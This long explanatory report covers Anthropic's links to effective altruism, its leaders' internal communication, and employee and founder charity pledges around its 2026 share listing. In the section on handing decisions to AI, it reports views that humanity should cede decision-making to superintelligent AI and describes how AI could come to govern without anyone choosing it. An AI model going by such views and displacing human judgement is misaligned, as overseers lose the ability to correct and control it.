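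Ben Mann, the early employee who now helps lead Labs, made the plainest declaration in a 2019 blog post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist", published before Anthropic existed.

Amanda Askell, a philosopher who helps write Claude's constitution, signed the 10% pledge and was once married to MacAskill. The founders Tom Brown and Jack Clark also signed it. Madata.gr's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός* lists Avital Balwit, Dario Amodei's chief of staff, as another signatory, and Takvim adds Evan Hubinger and Jacob Coxon. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and called it reckless, while Hubinger still runs one of its safety teams, so signing the pledge doesn't reliably show what someone thinks of the company.

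Another early investor, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the main funder of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. KSL reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally.

#### How many employees are involved

Infobae reported in November 2026 that the Wall Street Journal had counted at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees among the pledge's signatories. Madata.gr's summary of the same investigation includes investors in the 50, so the number of employees may be a little lower. But the Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

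On these figures, about one in every 200 people who have signed the pledge has worked at Anthropic, a large share for one company. Even if all 60 were still there, they would make up about 1% of its 5,300 employees. The count leaves out people who share the movement's beliefs but never signed. It may also include a few who wanted to give without sharing those beliefs, since the pledge's members include military veterans, PE teachers and an Olympic tennis medallist.

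Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta Superintelligence Labs combined. Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, so it has no obvious reason to embarrass the movement. The registrants were only about 1% of Anthropic's staff, but three of them were recruiters. If the recruiters went for work, the company evidently still saw the movement as a good place to recruit.

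### What Anthropic's leaders have said

In a 2023 New York Times podcast interview, Dario Amodei said he did not consider himself an effective altruist but was "very sympathetic to a lot of it", according to Shultz. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) notes that he has since insisted in press interviews that he is not a member of the movement.

In a March 2025 profile of the company by Steven Levy of Wired, Daniela Amodei said she was "not the expert on effective altruism" and did not identify with the terminology. Her impression was that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told Levy that she had met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization".

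Users of the Effective Altruism Forum objected almost at once, pointing to Daniela Amodei's marriage, her brother's pledge and the many colleagues who had worked for the movement's organisations. One critic said neither sibling had to adopt the label, but the company could have acknowledged that EA principles motivated many of its staff. Other users thought it was unfair to quote someone's wedding website.

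An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist joined the discussion and thought the quotes were misleading on their own. The employee described Anthropic as much closer to the movement than almost any other large company, but much less close than actual EA organisations. The employee also sympathised with anyone whose remarks a journalist might search for the most damning line.

### Testing the statements

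Arguments about Anthropic and effective altruism often mix up four separate claims: that a person calls herself an effective altruist, that she shares the movement's beliefs, that she has friends and funders in it, and that the company acts on the movement's behalf. None of these implies the others. For example, someone can give away a tenth of her salary and fear AI but dislike the label, or share a house with Karnofsky but reject his ideas.

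| Statement | Using the label | Sharing the beliefs | Friends and funders | Acting for the movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, 2023 | Denied | Largely admitted | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Dario Amodei, later interviews | Membership denied | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Daniela Amodei, 2025 | Denied | Not addressed | Played down | Not addressed |
| Askell, 2025 | Admitted for some staff | Played down | Played down | Denied, on one reading |

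Dario Amodei's 2023 answer fits the record well. Only he can say whether he identifies with the movement, and he volunteered that he agreed with much of it. His later denial that he was a member is harder to assess because effective altruism has no formal membership, but he is still on Giving What We Can's list of members.

Daniela Amodei's remark that she doesn't identify with the term may also be true. She could have been excited about the movement in 2017 and lost interest by 2025, especially after Bankman-Fried's fraud. Her statement that she was "not the expert" is accurate if she is comparing herself with her husband, but it suggests she knew the subject only from a distance.

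Her claim that the term was outdated is the weakest of the three. Thousands of people still used it, although it had become less fashionable after FTX, when some people who shared the movement's ideas stopped using the name. Within a year, three of her company's recruiters had signed up for one of the movement's conferences. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that the movement was "on an up right now".

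Askell's answer is fair if by a "theme" she meant the company's official purpose, but it is misleading as an account of what its early staff believed. Anthropic doesn't present itself as an EA organisation, and most of its work is building and selling AI models. But in one of its published values, it asks employees to choose what will benefit humanity most in the long run, which is very close to a longtermist's idea of doing good.

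Others at Anthropic have been more open about their social ties. In a 2026 post quoted by Transformer, Karnofsky discussed a possible conflict of interest, writing that many employees had social ties to AI safety circles and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

#### Does Anthropic act for the movement?

The best evidence of Anthropic's ties to effective altruism is the membership of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Critics on the forum pointed out in 2025 that all three trustees at the time had links to the movement. Robinson was one, another had been a managing director at GiveWell, and the third ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported. Trustees drawn from any other single movement would attract the same suspicion.

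But the trust's power is limited, and the two directors who joined the board in 2026 had backgrounds in business and government. Effective altruists gave Anthropic early funding, and many went to work there.

Effective altruists also disagree about what Anthropic should do. Some of Anthropic's harshest critics are effective altruists who want the company to stop building more powerful models. Karnofsky has argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, and those critics regard his argument as motivated reasoning. If Anthropic were acting for effective altruism, it would therefore be acting for only one side of this disagreement.

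### Attacks by political opponents

Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, used Anthropic's connection to effective altruism against it during the dispute over military use of Claude. In a statement on 27 February 2026, reproduced in *Department of War*, he accused the company of cloaking itself in "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'" while trying to strong-arm the military. He also declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which Duffy, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, considered a power play aimed at destroying the company. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position on mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

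Hegseth's explanation is not very convincing. Richard Chappell, a philosopher who supports effective altruism, told AFP, which produced The Standard's article, that the movement's three big causes were global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk. Autonomous weapons might count as a catastrophic risk, but many people who have never heard of the movement object to mass surveillance.

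In September 2026 a memo criticising effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained a copy, reported that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who did not work there. He accused effective altruists of building "the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also covers abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but does not directly tie Dario Amodei to any of them. One source close to the administration called him "the embodiment of an ideology" opposed to the president's agenda.

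David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump, has similarly described groups tied to effective altruism as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wants tougher AI regulation. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was also hostile, telling Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes the most detailed case for a coordinated network. It links safety campaigners to effective altruism through their former jobs, donors and political contributions. One of them is Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards. According to the article, he gave to a political committee that gets most of its money from a group Anthropic funds. Yet Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Such connections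 are weak evidence of coordination, because people who know each other and share funders can still disagree about almost everything Anthropic does.

These opponents generally cite friendships, funding and shared beliefs, which are easy to document, as evidence that Anthropic serves the movement, which is much harder to show. The company's leaders have responded mainly by rejecting the label, which does little to answer the accusation and did not stop the attacks in 2026. Rejecting it also gave Shultz, a critic of both the company and the movement, grounds for calling the siblings dishonest.

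### Misleading, or outgrown?

People who think Anthropic misleads the public base their case mainly on the impression its statements leave. Someone who knew nothing about the company might conclude from the Wired quotes that it resembled Google, where an employee may occasionally meet an effective altruist. Critics worry that leaders who are evasive about something so easy to check may also be evasive about things nobody can check. *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes a broader complaint about the company's candour, accusing its leaders of holding contradictory positions that keep shifting towards OpenAI's.

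Some effective altruists had a more practical complaint. They argued that the movement had given Anthropic staff, investment and ideas, and that if the people who benefited wouldn't acknowledge this, others would be less willing to support the institutions that had helped them. Defenders replied that Anthropic had repaid the movement through its safety research and the large gains its early investors made.

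In fairness to Anthropic's leaders, Levy's article described the family ties and early investors as well as giving the quotes, so readers did not get only the company's version. An offhand reply to a reporter also deserves less weight than a written policy. But Curi and Caputo concluded that the company had been working to distance itself from effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried's conviction and the administration's hostility gave it good reasons to do so.

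The other reading is that Anthropic has outgrown its origins. If all 50 pledgers counted by The Wall Street Journal had worked there at the end of 2023, they would have been one in six of its 300 employees. The same 50 would be fewer than one in 100 of the staff in September 2026. A product manager or data-centre engineer who joined that year may never have thought about effective altruism, so it would be wrong to call the whole workforce EA.

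This defence is weaker for March 2025, when the Wired article appeared. If Anthropic had grown steadily since the end of 2024, it had about 1,200 employees by then, and 50 pledgers would have been about 4% of them. More importantly, the pledgers are concentrated near the top of the company. They include three of the seven founders, who together control most shareholder votes, as well as the chief executive's chief of staff and a main author of Claude's constitution. Karnofsky, who rewrote the safety policy, helped to start the effective altruism movement.

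Growth therefore explains why effective altruism no longer describes the typical employee, but not why Daniela Amodei seemed so unfamiliar with it. Her answer was misleading about how close she and her colleagues were to effective altruism, though it doesn't show that the company secretly works for the movement. In 2023 her brother had also rejected the label but admitted sharing many of the ideas.

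## 2025 and 2026: how leaders and employees communicate inside the company

Anthropic's leaders choose their words carefully when reporters ask about effective altruism, but Dario Amodei says he is much franker with his staff. In February 2026 he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he probably spent "a third, maybe 40%" of his time making sure the company's culture was good. Anthropic had about 2,500 employees by then, and he could no longer follow every model and product in detail, so he thought it more useful to explain the company's strategy and values to everyone at once.

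According to Fore (2026), in *Dario Amodei has only 1 direct report, his chief of staff*, Amodei directly manages only that one person, and every other senior leader answers to Daniela Amodei. Most employees therefore know the chief executive mainly through what he says and writes.

### The talks and the Slack channel

Every two weeks Amodei speaks to the staff for an hour, bringing a document of three or four pages. He covers three or four topics, which may include Anthropic's models and products, the rest of the industry and geopolitics, and then takes questions. A large fraction of the company attends, in person or online. Employees call the talk a Dario Vision Quest, or DVQ, a name Amodei resisted because it made him sound as if he were going off to smoke peyote, a hallucinogenic cactus.

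Amodei also has a Slack channel where he posts his thoughts and answers employees' questions. Anthropic surveys its staff, and when people are worried about something, he writes about it there. He told the podcast he wanted a reputation for telling the company the truth and admitting problems, without the defensive "corpo speak" he thought was often necessary in public. Because he speaks to everyone directly, his message doesn't have to pass through six levels of managers.

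Amodei said he wouldn't call his internal writing essays. But the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), described him as leading his workforce through "essays, long memos posted in Slack" and the talks. The two accounts may differ only over what counts as an essay, because Amodei also publishes long essays for the public, which his staff read. One job candidate had to study his essays on the good and bad futures AI might bring, according to Znews' *Bên trong văn hóa của doanh nghiệp AI nghìn tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese summary of the Post's report.

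In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) compared this style to the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, founder of the investment firm Bridgewater, who encourages employees to give honest feedback to even the most senior people. Amodei talked mostly about his own honesty towards employees, which does not necessarily give them any influence on what he thinks.

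Growth has made it harder for employees to question Amodei in person. If each talk leaves half an hour for questions and each question takes three minutes, ten people can ask one. Everyone in a company of forty could then ask a question within eight weeks, but 5,300 employees would need about twenty years. Employees can ask far more questions on Slack, but Amodei has to choose which ones to answer, and a junior employee may hesitate to disagree with him in front of thousands of colleagues.

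Staff seem comfortable making fun of chief executive Dario Amodei. The Information's *How Dario Amodei Spread Anthropic’s Religion and Stirred Up Silicon Valley* drew on interviews with investors and current and former employees. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of that profile, some people at Anthropic joked that his fixation on Sam Altman was a medical syndrome. It is a good sign that employees can tease him about a personal grudge, although doing so is safer than opposing a product launch.

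### What employees believe

The Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees. It reported that Amodei's talks and writing have led people at the company to take for granted that machines are bound to overtake humans, that America has to hold back China's work on AI, and that Claude may be conscious.

An employee who left in 2026 described another widespread belief, that acquiring more power is the responsible thing for Anthropic to do because it will use that power responsibly. Amodei often tells staff about a future in which AI companies are as powerful as nation-states. The belief follows fairly naturally from the race to the top. But it can justify almost any expansion, and people who already see themselves as the responsible ones are poorly placed to notice when they stop acting responsibly.

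The Post's anonymous sources can't show how many employees think this way, but the newspaper also saw a screenshot of a hiring manager's text. After Anthropic turned down one candidate, the manager wrote that the culture interview was "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". The manager, who was writing to a stranger, evidently knew how the company looks from outside and may well have been joking.

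Amodei's private and public estimates of the risk of catastrophe are close. In a 2022 internal memo made public through court records, he put the chance that artificial general intelligence would destroy or permanently stunt humanity at 20 to 30%. His public estimates since then have ranged from 10 to 25%, according to Spider's Web's *Apokalipsa na własnych warunkach. Czy Dario Amodei uratuje wizerunek Doliny Krzemowej?* (2026). The private figure is somewhat higher, which gives a little support to Jacob Coxon's complaint that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, though the two ranges overlap.

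The evidence about how Anthropic's staff discuss Claude's possible consciousness comes partly from visitors. Co-founder Chris Olah has held private meetings with dozens of religious scholars to discuss how to give Claude good values. At a dinner in April 2026, Rabbi Mois Navon, who wrote his dissertation on the ethics of machine consciousness, noticed that Olah and his colleagues were talking about Claude as more than software. "They're relating to it like a conscious being," he thought, according to The Indian Express' *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them*. This is one guest's impression of a few people, and it is little evidence of how other employees, such as those in Seoul or in sales, talk about Claude.

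#### Surveys

In *AI #191* in October 2026, Mowshowitz mentioned a survey in which 58% of Anthropic staff expected Claude to make a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery by 2027. He thought the figure was absurdly low, and agreed with another commentator that over 95% of staff should have expected it, because such a discovery was clearly more likely than not, even if it was less than 95% certain.

His reasoning is right if the question asked people what they thought would probably happen. If everyone put the chance at 70%, everyone should have answered yes. So the result suggests that about two in five employees either thought the discovery unlikely or were unsure. That is a lot of disagreement about Claude's abilities for a company whose staff supposedly share one view of the future. Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, but Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis a few weeks later, so some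 staff might answer differently today.

Employees also differ about their own prospects. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many participants in Anthropic's 2025 study of its engineers and researchers worried about losing the deeper skills they needed to write and criticise code. One said it felt like "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Some were optimistic in the short term but expected AI to do everything eventually. Anthropic published these worries itself, which supports Amodei's claim that the company acknowledges problems. It has been less open about the regular surveys he mentioned on the podcast, which could show whether employees trust their leaders and whether people who joined in 2026 answer differently from those who joined in 2022.

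### Two leaked messages

Amodei's frankness depends on employees keeping what he tells them private. At least two of his Slack messages have reached the press, and they show different weaknesses in this arrangement.

In 2024 Anthropic ruled out Saudi Arabia as an investor, according to a news report listed in the *'Anthropic' directory*. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He admitted that this would probably enrich dictators and said he was not thrilled about it. But he argued that staying at the frontier would be much harder without Gulf capital, and that it was difficult to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

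Amodei had argued publicly that democracies needed to stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. In his message, he kept that view but told employees plainly that Anthropic was about to do something in tension with it. He mentioned dictators, which a press release would probably not have done. Anthropic went ahead, and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, joined its funding round that September.

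A former employee told the Post that Anthropic investigated a leak of Amodei's views on Middle Eastern money and fired the person it identified as the source. Znews gives no date for the leak, but this is presumably the same message. Anthropic declined to comment on the investigation. Most companies would fire someone for leaking the chief executive's messages, and Amodei could not stay candid for long if every post appeared in Wired. But the public learned about an important policy change, and the company's reasons for it, only because someone leaked the message.

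The second message came out of the dispute with the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to let the military use Claude for any lawful purpose. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not in good conscience agree. After the deadline passed that evening, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Altman announced that OpenAI had signed a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei then wrote to his staff on Slack. He called OpenAI "mendacious" and said the facts suggested a pattern of behaviour he had often seen from Altman, according to *The decadelong feud shaping the future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal article reproduced by Mint.

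Amodei wrote this memo, often called the March memo, in the last days of February, and it leaked in early March. He then apologised publicly for its tone. He said he had written it within hours of the announcements and that it did not reflect his considered views.

In other remarks to colleagues, according to Mint, Amodei compared the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called an OpenAI executive's $25 million donation to a pro-Trump political committee "evil". He also compared OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product. People inside Anthropic speak of presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". In public, Anthropic was milder. Its Super Bowl advertisement mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in its chatbot but did not name the company.

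The Gulf message was more honest than anything Anthropic would have said in public, because it admitted a downside. The message about OpenAI was also unfiltered, but Amodei said it was not what he thought once he had calmed down. Employees who read it that evening could not have known this, and Amodei might never have corrected the message if nobody had leaked it. When one person explains the company's rivals, politics and moral position to thousands of colleagues, his bad moods can shape how they see the world.

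Leaks also become harder to prevent as the company grows. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a particular message, the chance that someone leaks it is 0.4% with 40 employees, 22% with 2,500 and 41% with 5,300. Amodei will probably have to write less freely, accept that the public will read much of what he writes, or punish leakers more severely. Punishment could also frighten people who have legitimate concerns, even though California law and Anthropic's own policy protect certain reports about safety.

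Amodei has long been secretive towards outsiders. The profile in 凤凰网 recounts that when he worked at OpenAI, he wrote memos on a computer with no internet connection and handed colleagues printed copies. He also made many of his team's Slack channels private while OpenAI still encouraged its staff to share research. Geoffrey Irving, a former colleague, told the Post that Amodei feared his ideas about building stronger AI would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

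### Handing decisions to AI

Anthropic employees' beliefs became a public controversy in November 2026. Axios reported on 25 November that some employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, spoke in favor of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

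Altman had made a similar point in October, after reports that Anthropic was consulting religious leaders. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Vs Anthropic*, he was uncomfortable with people ascribing "religious force or a surrender of human judgment" to AI models and called this a real safety issue. The worry is reasonable, because employees who regard Claude as wise or conscious may be slower to overrule it. However, Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, so he benefits if people think Anthropic's staff worship their product.

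In a denial reported by Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes. He distinguished letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car, from letting it govern society. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

The Axios report and Amodei's answer could both be right, because Axios was describing what some employees think and Amodei was answering for himself and the company. It also matters whether an employee is predicting something or wishing for it. Someone who expects people to give AI more and more decisions, because AI decides faster and better, may dread the result. Axios did not indicate that most employees held this view, and its report is poor evidence of what the company plans to do.

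Amodei's distinction fits a car, whose passenger chooses the destination and can take a taxi tomorrow, better than it fits AI systems that perform thousands of connected tasks. If those systems write a government's budgets, assess its weapons and draft its laws, officials might formally approve each decision without being able to judge it. AI would then be governing without anyone having chosen to let it. Mowshowitz made a similar point in *AI #196*, where he rejected the accusation that Anthropic plans to hand over power but argued that it has no plan for avoiding this. If he is right, a sincere denial from Amodei is not enough. Coxon objects to anyone settling such questions inside one company.

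### Does open argument change decisions?

Amodei said on the podcast that everyone at Anthropic was "debating and discussing how best to accomplish the mission". This debate could improve the company's decisions, or mainly help employees understand and accept what their leaders have already decided.

The best evidence for the second view comes from people who have dealt with the company. According to Znews, some participants in discussions with Anthropic told the Post that employees regularly repeated the chief executive's positions. Anthropic has held private events for academics, think-tank experts and media figures. Arpit Gupta, an economist at New York University who attended a two-day programme, felt the company was unhappy with the public debate about AI and wanted to change it.

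Employees may repeat Amodei's positions even if he didn't persuade them after they joined. People who already agree with him are more likely to apply, and the culture interview probably favours them. An employee who joined because one of his essays convinced them will naturally sound like him. Staff may also feel obliged to give visitors the official line, even if they argue about it among themselves.

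At a private meeting with investors and advisers in early 2026, Amodei rejected advice from a director, not an employee. The director suggested a campaign to improve AI's image by publicising its benefits for drug discovery. Amodei refused on the spot, saying that this time the issue was more existential, according to 凤凰网. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with gloomy images, including a row of gravestones. One investor said Amodei was more like a religious leader than a chief executive. Others complained that he ignored advice even from experienced technology executives about serious threats to the company, such as the clash with the Pentagon.

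Investors may dislike the stubbornness that a safety-minded company needs. A leader who gave way to them easily would probably not have refused Hegseth. But someone who trusts his own judgement that much needs colleagues who can change his mind. The only matter on which Amodei admits that his employees overruled him is the name of the talks, and none of these accounts describes a major decision that Anthropic reversed because staff objected in a talk or on Slack.

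That silence is weak evidence, because outsiders usually can't see when an objection succeeds. If a researcher persuades Amodei to delay a launch, the public sees only a later launch. Confidentiality agreements also cover most of what former employees could say about such arguments. Ivan Vendrov lost every argument he had at Anthropic, but he was a junior employee there for a few months, when the company was much smaller. The February 2026 decision to drop the promise to pause would be a far better test. The company announced it in the same month that Amodei praised its internal debates. An account of what staff said beforehand, and whether the text changed as a result, would show how much those debates matter.

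Outside criticism has produced more visible results. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to Congress and that would have overridden many state laws. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, responded by listing nine of the company's actions that he thought contradicted its stated concern about safety. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Amodei's long public reply. Amodei wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism "basically every day", and conceded that the company could have handled three of the nine matters better: the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress that blamed hacking incidents involving Claude on a misconfiguration.

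Anthropic later retracted part of what it had told Congress, but Amodei did not change his position on the larger questions. He defended the revised safety policy as necessary for flexibility and described heavy spending on computing as ordinary business. He also listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety, including adopting strict safeguards against biological weapons and supporting SB 53. In the reply he is direct, detailed and willing to admit mistakes, qualities he also claims for his internal messages. He ends by returning to his starting point, the race to the top.

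Employees know much more than Calvin about what the company is doing, and they can object before a decision becomes public. They also have shares, careers and friendships at stake. Anthropic could test their independence by surveying them anonymously about disputed policies, shortly before Amodei speaks about each one and again a week later. If most of them moved towards his position every time, whatever it was, that would be a reason to worry, even if he had been honest with them.

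## 2026: charity pledges and the wealth created by the share listing

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away most of their shares, and about half of its employees have pledged part of theirs. When the company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, these pledges covered well over $100 billion of stock. The pledges are some of the best evidence that the people who run Anthropic are not there mainly for the money, but it is less clear that the pledges make it easier to put safety ahead of the share price.

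### The founders' pledge

Ivan Vendrov remembers a recruiter asking him in 2022 to pledge two-thirds of his equity. The recruiter added that "all the co-founders have made the pledge". Vendrov was not sure whether the job offer depended on his answer.

The founders now say they will donate 80% of their wealth. They apparently mentioned the figure in passing in a recorded conversation at the end of 2024, but it became widely known through Dario Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he published on 26 January 2026, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. Either the founders had raised their pledge since 2022 or Vendrov misremembered the fraction.

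Amodei presented the pledge as a response to inequality. Fortune (2026) reported that he feared "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". He pointed out that Elon Musk was already richer than John D. Rockefeller had been at the height of the Gilded Age. He criticised wealthy people in technology who regard philanthropy as fraudulent or useless, calling their attitude "cynical and nihilistic".

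The prospectus describes the pledges more guardedly, as voluntary statements of charitable intent that each founder can revoke and that create no legal obligation, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*, a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch's reporting. It also refers to 80% of each founder's shares, while Amodei promised 80% of their wealth in his essay. The two amounts are probably almost the same, because the founders presumably own little besides Anthropic stock, but the prospectus's wording could leave out cash they raise by selling shares.

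KSL, which carried the Associated Press's report, valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price of $83 a share. The share counts in the prospectus support that figure. According to Financial Express, the prospectus lists between 241 million and 245 million shares for each founder, or about 1.70 billion in total, and 80% of those would be worth $113 billion. In March, Transformer had estimated the same pledge at $37.8 billion. The pledge's value tripled in eight months because the share price rose, while the promised fraction stayed the same. If all seven founders keep the pledge, each will still have about $4 billion at the listing price.

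### The employee match

Employees can pledge shares to charities of their choice, and Anthropic adds more. The terms depend on when a person joined, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Staff hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, and the company adds one share for each one pledged.

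Suppose two employees each have 100,000 vested shares and both pledge the maximum.

| | Hired before 17 May 2024 | Hired later |
|---|---|---|
| Shares pledged | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares the company adds | 150,000 | 25,000 |
| Shares for charity | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Value to charity at $83 | $16.6 million | $4.15 million |
| Value the employee keeps at $83 | $4.15 million | $6.2 million |

In the example, the early employee's charities receive twice as many shares as she originally owned. Someone only mildly interested in charity might accept such generous terms, so taking part is weaker evidence of devotion than an unmatched gift would be. But nobody gets richer by pledging, and the early employee gives up more than $4 million.

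About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News. The rate among those eligible may be much higher, because Anthropic's equity takes six months to start vesting. If the workforce grew steadily in the year to September 2026, about 2,000 of its 5,300 members had been there for less than six months. If only people with vested shares can pledge, about four-fifths of those eligible would be taking part. The rate is lower if newcomers can pledge unvested shares.

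Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges employees made before 30 September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, another summary of TechCrunch's reporting. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of stock and that the company would add about $53 billion, or $2.30 for every dollar. If pledges were matched at either one-to-one or three-to-one, that average implies that about 65% of the pledged shares came from people on the three-to-one terms. Anthropic had around 540 employees on 17 May 2024 if it hired steadily that year, so early staff who made up perhaps a tenth of the later workforce made most of the pledges by value.

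At least one employee has described the pledge as legally binding, which would make it much firmer than the founders'. TechCrunch's estimate still assumes that employees will keep their promises.

### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a third commitment, to give 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. It said the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as those who lose work to AI. Anthropic had already promised $200 million to study and address AI's economic effects, and said that "bolder approaches may be needed". UA.News counts the $200 million as the fund's first commitment, although Anthropic promised it before announcing the fund.

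The board may add another 2% of the company's shares to the fund each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%, but it doesn't have to, according to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*. The company did not initially give a baseline for the rise, but TechCrunch later reported that it was the listing price, which puts the first threshold at about $124.50 a share. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the share awards that companies give executives for meeting growth targets, and said it was "instead directing that equity to the public benefit", according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Commits 5% Of Its Shares For Public Benefit*.

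The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, so it does not have to publish a list of its grants or pay out roughly 5% of its assets each year, as an independent American foundation would. Anthropic argues that this structure gives it more flexibility, such as the ability to pay individuals directly. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. It also plans to publish a report on its public benefit work, though it can decide how much to disclose in it. When Anthropic announced the fund, it did not say who would choose the recipients or when the fund would start paying out money.

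Anthropic owns the fund, so shares moved into it stay under the company's control. The public gains only when the fund gives something away. Other shareholders also bear part of the cost, since the fund and the match together come to about 1.4 billion shares, roughly 8% of the company.

Musk, who runs a competing AI company, recommended giving the shares "directly to the public" and said he would do this himself. Vijar Kohli, chief executive of a firm called Golden Door, complained that Anthropic was diluting other investors' voting rights and giving influence to whoever ran the fund. Terms in the prospectus largely address this complaint. thezvi explained that the fund will hold Class N shares, which carry no vote until someone outside the company buys them.

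Anthropic said the fund, the match and the founders' and employees' pledges would together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The published numbers add up to about 3 billion shares, which is closer to 18%, so the claim is slightly high but not misleading.

### The $156 billion estimate

TechCrunch's widely quoted estimate of $156 billion leaves out the founders. It combines about $80 billion in the fund, $23 billion in employees' pledges and $53 billion in matching shares, all valued at about $95 a share. At that price, the total represents about 1.64 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes it by about $1.64 billion. The table applies the same share counts to other prices and shows the founders' pledge separately.

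| Share price | Fund | Employees' pledges | Match | Total | Founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $41.50, half the listing price | $35 billion | $10 billion | $23 billion | $68 billion | $56 billion |
| $83, the listing price | $70 billion | $20 billion | $46 billion | $136 billion | $112 billion |
| $95, TechCrunch's assumption | $80 billion | $23 billion | $53 billion | $156 billion | $128 billion |
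| $124.50, if the board adds nothing | $105 billion | $30 billion | $69 billion | $204 billion | $168 billion |
| $124.50, if the board adds 2% | $147 billion | $30 billion | $69 billion | $246 billion | $168 billion |

On its first day of trading, the stock opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. That drop reduced the value of the three commitments TechCrunch counted by about $24 billion. The board's choice at $124.50 would be worth about $42 billion, more than the total that employees themselves have pledged.

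### From pledge to spending

A pledged share still belongs to the person who pledged it. They may later give it to a charity or, more often for large gifts of stock, to a donor-advised fund. This is a charitable account in which donors give up their shares immediately but can recommend grants later, with no deadline. A charity can't spend the money until it receives a grant. TechCrunch noted that such accounts could limit the early effect of employees' gifts.

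By these standards, nearly all the money in the estimates was still at the first stage when Anthropic listed. According to KSL, many employees could not sell or give away most of their shares until the following spring. Anthropic had given $50 million to the city of San Francisco, but a company representative told TechCrunch that the money did not come from the fund. The US Treasury secretary said at least one founder would soon donate to the government's savings scheme for children.

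Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expected more urgency from AI donors, who believe the next few years could bring great danger or great progress. Adam Nash, whose company Daffy provides donor-advised funds to Anthropic's staff, also expects them to give quickly, though he has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

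Even willing donors may struggle to spend this much well. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving has directed about $8 billion since 2014, and the founders' pledge is worth fourteen times that at the listing price. "Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," said Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that connects donors with scientific projects. Some charities have begun preparing. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, spent 2026 building up its supply of handsets so it could reach more people if donations arrived.

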